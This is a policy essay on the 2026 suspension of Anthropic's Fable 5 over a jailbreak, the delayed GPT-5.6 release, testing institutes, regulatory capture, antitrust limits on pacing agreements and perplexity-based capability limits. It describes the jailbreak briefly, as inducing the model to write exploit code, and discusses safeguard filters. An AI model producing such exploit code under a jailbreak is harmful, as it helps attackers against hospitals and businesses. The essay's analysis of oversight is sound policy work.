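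Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's position more plausible because an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might be controlled technology. But that argument supports a ban on particular answers better than a ban on the whole model, unless the company's filters don't work. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the Commerce Department dropped the controls a week later, before the question was settled.

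### What the evidence showed

Officials and Anthropic gave incompatible accounts of the jailbreak. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, the former White House adviser, as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

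Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's review of Amazon's report. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested, including some much weaker ones and China's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, switching off Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of any capability. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and Fudan University points out that the company had its reputation to protect before a possible share sale. The government published no tests of its own, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's results are right.

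On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations, about 100 according to Maldonado (2026), *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its testers and computing power for the tests.

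Researchers from the Commerce Department's testing center examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department ordered the shutdown over a weakness that its experts might have considered minor. Having those experts check the weakness before sending the letter would have taken a few days at most.

The missing check hurt Anthropic's customers. Maldonado reports that British lawmakers said hospitals, businesses and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Buyers may now avoid relying on the best American models, or choose open-weight Chinese ones that US officials cannot withdraw.

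Politics made the order harder to trust. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. According to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order as proof he had been right. None of this proves retaliation, and the government next approached a company with which it had much better relations.

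### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the order against Anthropic. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of customers and sent their names to the government for comment. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations. OpenAI had concluded that the model did not reach the Critical level for hacking under its own safety framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

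The government issued no order this time. According to sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick called Sam Altman and warned him not to release the model without approval. OpenAI had good reason to take the warning seriously after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. It cooperated but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

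The testing center then examined the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He approved of government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

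OpenAI said the government had given it a green light, but a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (*Scoop*, 2026). The official cited the June executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing. If the official is right, nobody in government was responsible for the delay, and OpenAI would have had no decision to appeal.

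### Does June argue for a standing authority?

Dean Ball, who proposed licensed private verifiers, told Fortune that the United States already had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that officials privately accept that a completely hands-off policy is untenable. If governments are going to intervene whatever the law says, refusing to create an authority leaves the decision to whichever official has a power they can use and whichever company executive can reach that official.

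The government certainly acted fast enough on Fable 5, restricting it about a day after hearing of the jailbreak. The FAA took more than four months to ground the MAX after the first crash, despite an alarming estimate from its own analysts. But the Commerce Department acted on a report from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and published no evidence that anyone independent had checked the report. A standing authority would need to act promptly on serious warnings and show that they had been independently checked.

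Rasser proposes an agency that would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim. If it confirmed the claim, it could issue a temporary order, but would have to justify the order in writing within 30 days or let it lapse. The remedy would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might call only for a repair and closer monitoring, while a more useful one might call for restricted access. The agency could save emergency orders for acute threats. Under this scheme, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online in June while Anthropic trained its new filter.

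Three days could be too long if hackers were already using a jailbreak against hospitals. An agency would then need to act first and defend its decision afterwards, which Anthropic's framework would allow.

Maldonado would use the method that already works for software flaws. The government would tell the company about the jailbreak privately, give it time to fix the problem and restrict the model only if the fix failed. Before restricting an American model, officials would also have to show that open-weight and foreign models could not do the same thing. That second condition goes too far, because a dangerous ability is much easier to get from a service with hundreds of millions of users than from a model people have to install themselves. A fix to the service might therefore be justified even if the other model keeps the ability.

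All these schemes need an agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they need and how easily others could discover them. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first measure, since other models could do the same. Companies should not have final control over the scale, because they would be grading their own failures, but a regulator could adopt it and check the scores.

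### Who would do the checking?

The US testing center had about 30 staff in July, according to Rasser, and had completed more than 40 evaluations. It had agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. To give each of the six companies in the White House accord a six-person team, the size of METR's at Anthropic, the center would need 36 people, more than its whole staff. By comparison, the FAA's certification service employs about 1,300 people and still delegates most of its work.

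Britain's institute is much larger than the American center, though estimates of the gap vary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding at almost six times the center's and its staff at more than three times. ABC News reported eight times the funding, and Rasser puts it at about ten. British testers also worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. They and the other testers found no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but they had not ruled out narrow ones like Amazon's. Even a well-staffed institute will miss some problems, so it needs a way to handle reports that arrive after a release.

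| | US center | UK AI Security Institute | What the cases suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 30 | More than three times as many | A team for each leading developer, and others free for emergencies |
| Yearly budget | Up to $10 million | Roughly six to ten times as much | $84 million to $100 million, by American estimates |
| Access | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | A legal right that covers internal models and later changes |
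| Power over a release | None of its own | None of its own | Temporary orders, with written evidence and an appeal |

In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the center into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped center would cost about $84 million a year. All of these sums are small compared with the cost of switching off a product that businesses around the world depend on.

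Money would not protect the center from its own government. Collin Burns, who lost the job of director within days in April, had been a researcher at Anthropic. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that many people attributed the loss of the job to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Transformer reports that the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June, when an independent account of Fable 5 would have been most useful. On the day the controls ended, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked for publication to resume. The center has not stopped publishing entirely, since the website of its parent institute, NIST, lists later work on Chinese models, including one that came out in August.

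Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed terms and require it to publish unclassified findings. Fixed terms offer limited protection. The head of the FAA has a five-year term by law, but Michael Whitaker took the job in October 2023 and left when the presidency changed hands in January 2025. A duty to publish may be the better protection, because a new director could not quietly drop it. If that duty had applied in June, the Commerce Department would have had to publish its evidence against Fable 5, so Anthropic, Amazon and rival testers could have checked it.

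## Whether a shared body would entrench the leading companies

A regulator could make AI safer and still help the largest companies keep competitors out. Opponents of a shared body think it would probably shut out competitors, and some suspect that is its purpose. Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, which builds language models for businesses and governments. When Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the leading AI companies set safety standards together, Gomez called the plan a "cartel by any other name" (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*). David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI at the time, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

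The same week as Gomez's attack, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a conference that market forces could manage the risks without new laws. He would let each company judge its own tools and pause if it felt it was losing control. At a meeting hosted by King Charles, Huang said that lawmakers should regulate products instead of AI itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*).

Developers of open models, which anyone can download, also worry about licensing. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the open-source group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that it would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to hold the best models, and that everyone else would find it harder to study those models or defend themselves against anyone who misused them.

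### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Suppose that passing a shared body's tests costs each company $20 million a year, whatever its size, mostly for specialist staff, secure computers and lawyers. The table compares what three imaginary companies would pay under this flat cost with what they would pay under a levy that raises the same $60 million total in proportion to their revenue.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Each pays $20 million | They share $60 million by revenue |
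|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $20 billion | 0.1% of revenue | $57 million (0.3%) |
| Mid-sized developer | $1 billion | 2% of revenue | $2.9 million (0.3%) |
| Startup | $50 million | 40% of revenue | $0.1 million (0.3%) |

If every company pays the same amount, a startup will probably close or sell itself to a large developer. Waiting adds to the cost, since a startup that spends $5 million a month needs another $5 million to get through a 30-day review.

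Europe's data protection law shows that the worry is reasonable. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. Within a week of the law taking effect in May 2018, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

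### Who writes the tests, and who checks them

Large developers would also have more influence over the rules. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process. In August 2026, smaller AI companies complained that Washington was keeping its AI rulebook private after the leading companies had reviewed it (Nolan, 2026).

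Companies have manipulated safety standards to block competitors before. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American states adopt as law, was due to vote on allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a damages award against one of the steel companies in 1988, but by then the plastic-pipe maker that sued had lost years of sales.

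A single body could also make the same mistake about every model. Suppose any one set of tests has a 10% chance of missing a certain dangerous ability. If five companies rely on the same tests, there is a 10% chance that all five miss it. If they use five independent sets, that chance falls to one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one company misses it rises to 41%. Separate tests therefore help only if the testers share what they find, so that one tester's discovery protects everyone. This is a reason to prefer several testers who must report to one another over a single body or five companies working in private.

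### Stigler's railways

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler's standard explanation for regulatory capture, argues that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. On this view, the companies may have wanted the regulator from the start.

The mechanism works because companies have more reason to pay attention than customers do. Suppose a rule gives five companies an extra $100 million each and costs 250 million customers $2 each. Each company will hire lobbyists, but hardly any customers will spend an hour fighting over $2. Politicians need money and votes, and the companies are better organised to supply both.

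Stigler thought established companies most wanted to control who could enter their market. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines' routes and fares, had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Truck weight limits were another example. Texas and Louisiana once limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A rule meant only to protect the roads would not have depended on the number of stations.

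The theory fits the fact that the richest AI companies are among those pushing hardest for regulation. But their opponents have a financial interest too. Nvidia sells chips to many kinds of developers, so it profits when more of them build models quickly. In July 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to support open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly lobbying for tighter controls, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI*. Since both sides have money at stake, it makes more sense to judge a rule by how it would affect a new competitor than by who supports it.

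Airlines also show that a country can have safety regulation without this kind of protection. Congress began removing the board's control over routes and fares in 1978 but kept the Federal Aviation Administration's safety rules. New airlines entered the market, and flying continued to get safer. An AI body could similarly have the power to judge whether a model was dangerous, but not to decide how many developers the market needed.

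### How to keep the market open

Exempting smaller companies addresses much of the argument about cost. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for rules that exempt companies not working at the frontier. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold or the $1 billion research threshold in Anthropic's proposed law, the hypothetical $20 million cost would be 4% of revenue or 2% of research spending. The price of chips would keep out far more competitors than this cost would.

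But an exemption can fail in two ways. Business customers might insist on a certificate even from developers that the law exempts. And if the threshold depends on computing power alone, more companies will cross it as chips become cheaper. A threshold based on abilities, as Hassabis proposes, would avoid the second problem.

A levy based on revenue would protect small members, but the large developer in the example would pay 95% of the budget and might expect to be obeyed. A fixed legal duty to pay would at least stop it from withholding money after a verdict against it. A public majority on the board would help too, though FINRA's attempt to abandon its own shows that the law needs to protect that majority. For safety standards, the body that accredits American standards groups has traditionally applied a stricter test, allowing no single interest group more than a third of the votes. A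 rule like that would have made the steel companies' plan much harder to carry out.

Hassabis would give open-source developers seats on the board, but seats would not solve their main problem. A company that sells access to a model can put filters around it, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. If the body required every model to refuse dangerous requests reliably, a closed model might pass while an equally capable open one failed. The body could instead assess how much danger a new model adds beyond that of models people can already download. This would be fairer to open developers, but a single careless release would lower the standard for every later model.

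### When competitors may cooperate

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, and usually judge others by their effects on competition.

Sharing security information rarely causes antitrust trouble. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law, because technical details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans. The 2015 cybersecurity law, which is due to expire in December 2026, explicitly exempts such exchanges. The exemption does not cover exchanges of price information, customer lists or future competitive plans.

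| What AI companies might do | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about an attack or a jailbreak | Low risk, if they leave out prices, customers and product plans |
| Develop a common safety test | Usually lawful, if the process is fair to competitors |
| Decide separately to delay a model | Lawful |
| Jointly ask Congress for a limit that binds everyone | Protected, even if the law would hurt competitors |
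| Promise one another to delay models or stay below a limit | High risk without a law or a formal exemption |

The protection for joint lobbying comes from a 1961 Supreme Court case in which railways had campaigned for laws that hurt truckers. That protection lets competitors seek the kind of rule that worried Stigler, so the safeguards have to be in the rule itself.

Good intentions are a weak defence for a private agreement to limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because defendants under the Sherman Act cannot argue that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

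A European case shows how companies can lawfully agree on one technical standard and break competition law by agreeing on another. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen held technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid that cleans diesel exhaust. The European Commission did not object to their agreeing on a standard filler neck for the tank. But they also agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, which removed the pressure to clean exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. An agreement among AI companies would also limit how far rivals competed to improve a product, although the companies would say they were making their products safer, whereas the carmakers had agreed to make theirs less clean.

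### The proposals to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic's policy institute raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in AI development. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. The next month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing development if necessary (Fortune, 2026).

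Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would admit embedded assessors, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination in the second is "legally challenging" and needs government support.

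Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported the proposals the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action in California. They argue that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow down, which would make a paid subscription less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The subscribers accept that each company is free to slow down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public support for a rival's proposals may not be enough to show that.

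Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei writes in his essay that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which gives this criticism some support.

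Under a common limit on capability, smaller rivals could catch up while the leaders waited, so the limit would not protect the leaders the way a costly licence would. But it could still raise the leaders' profits, because customers would keep paying while the leaders no longer had to spend money racing one another.

OpenAI made its own offer on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and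 Brockman do not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### What would the limit measure?

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Before each word of a test passage, the model gives a probability to every word that could come next. The formulas are

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the word that actually came next)

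perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a model gives the correct words in a four-word passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Its loss is about 1.73 and its perplexity about 5.7, which is equivalent to the average uncertainty of choosing among five or six equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. To compare their models, companies would have to use the same passages. They would also have to count in the same units, because each company divides text into pieces differently.

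Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in November and accepted that this would show competitors its position more clearly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR as saying that perplexity is a better basis for a limit than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same number of chips.

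On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also describes serious drawbacks to using perplexity. Perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could game it easily, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. That could be dangerous, since OpenAI itself wants companies to produce special safety documents before continuing frontier reinforcement learning.

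Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of ability rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did overall (95% confidence range: 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, a limit that stopped all progress on perplexity would at most halve the speed of improvement. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies would put more effort into whatever the limit left out.

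One alternative is to limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that companies could not evade by relabelling their work. They would rather count some harmless research as capability work than miss real capability work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. An embedded assessor could check several of these measures together, and they would be harder to game than a single score.

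### What legal cover would it need?

Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one companies could adopt individually. Acting individually would be safest legally, but a company that promises nothing to its rivals can drop its limit when a rival passes it. The more firmly the companies bind one another, the more the arrangement looks like the agreement the subscribers are suing over.

Amodei wants the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work. He is probably right about sharing test results or warnings, but even a waiver might be too weak to protect a binding limit on products. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, could say that his agency would not object, but customers could still sue under antitrust law and collect three times their losses if they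 won.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow one a defence against antitrust claims. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether the procedure could support a limit on AI models.

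A law that imposed the limit would be simpler, because companies would obey a statute instead of a deal with their rivals. Amodei (2026) now asks for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would include risk assessments, testing and embedded assessors, as well as speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development. Legislators would still have to choose the measure, and companies would lobby over it.

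### Models outside the agreement

None of this would bind a developer that stayed outside the shared body. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier, and many American companies use them because they are cheap and easy to adapt. OpenAI expects open models to get closer and closer to today's frontier. Brockman calls the time before that happens the "defenders window", when people who protect computer systems can use the best models before attackers have anything similar.

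Suppose that in January 2027 the leading companies could build a model that breaks into well-protected networks, and that open-weight developers are six months behind. The effect of an agreement depends on what it delays.

| What the leading companies do | When they have the ability | When anyone can download it | Defenders' head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build it and give it only to defenders at first | January 2027 | July 2027 | Six months |
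| Delay it for a year, while outsiders carry on | January 2028 | July 2027 | None |
| Delay it for a year, which also delays outsiders by a year | January 2028 | July 2028 | Six months, plus an extra year to prepare |

An agreement to restrict access to a model can work even if some developers don't join, provided defenders use the time to fix their systems. But an agreement not to build the model could leave defenders worse off, because developers outside the agreement might build it first.

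If the leading companies slow down, how fast outsiders progress will depend largely on how much they rely on the leaders' work. Some train their models on the answers of more advanced ones, a method called distillation, and many learn from published research. These developers would have less to copy. Export controls on chips hold back Chinese developers in particular. No one knows how much progress outsiders would make without the leaders, but a long pause would give them a strong reason to try to advance on their own.

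Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger. A lead of some months could not provide that much time if outsiders carried on at full speed, so the plan's third step tries to include China. Until China joined, the leading companies could safely delay a model only while they stayed ahead.

Governments can partly control how businesses use outside models. Once Hassabis's tests became compulsory, American cloud companies would be unable to offer an untested Chinese frontier model. Huang's idea of regulating products has an advantage here, because a safety rule for hospital software would apply whether the model inside it came from OpenAI or a Chinese company. Neither approach would stop a hacker who runs a downloaded model at home.

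Rules that applied only to members could also send their customers to competitors. If a bank could no longer buy the latest American model, it might switch to a Chinese one that nobody had tested. Members could guard against this by lifting a limit as soon as an outside model exceeded it. They would lose fewer customers by joining, but the least careful developer would decide when everyone else could speed up.
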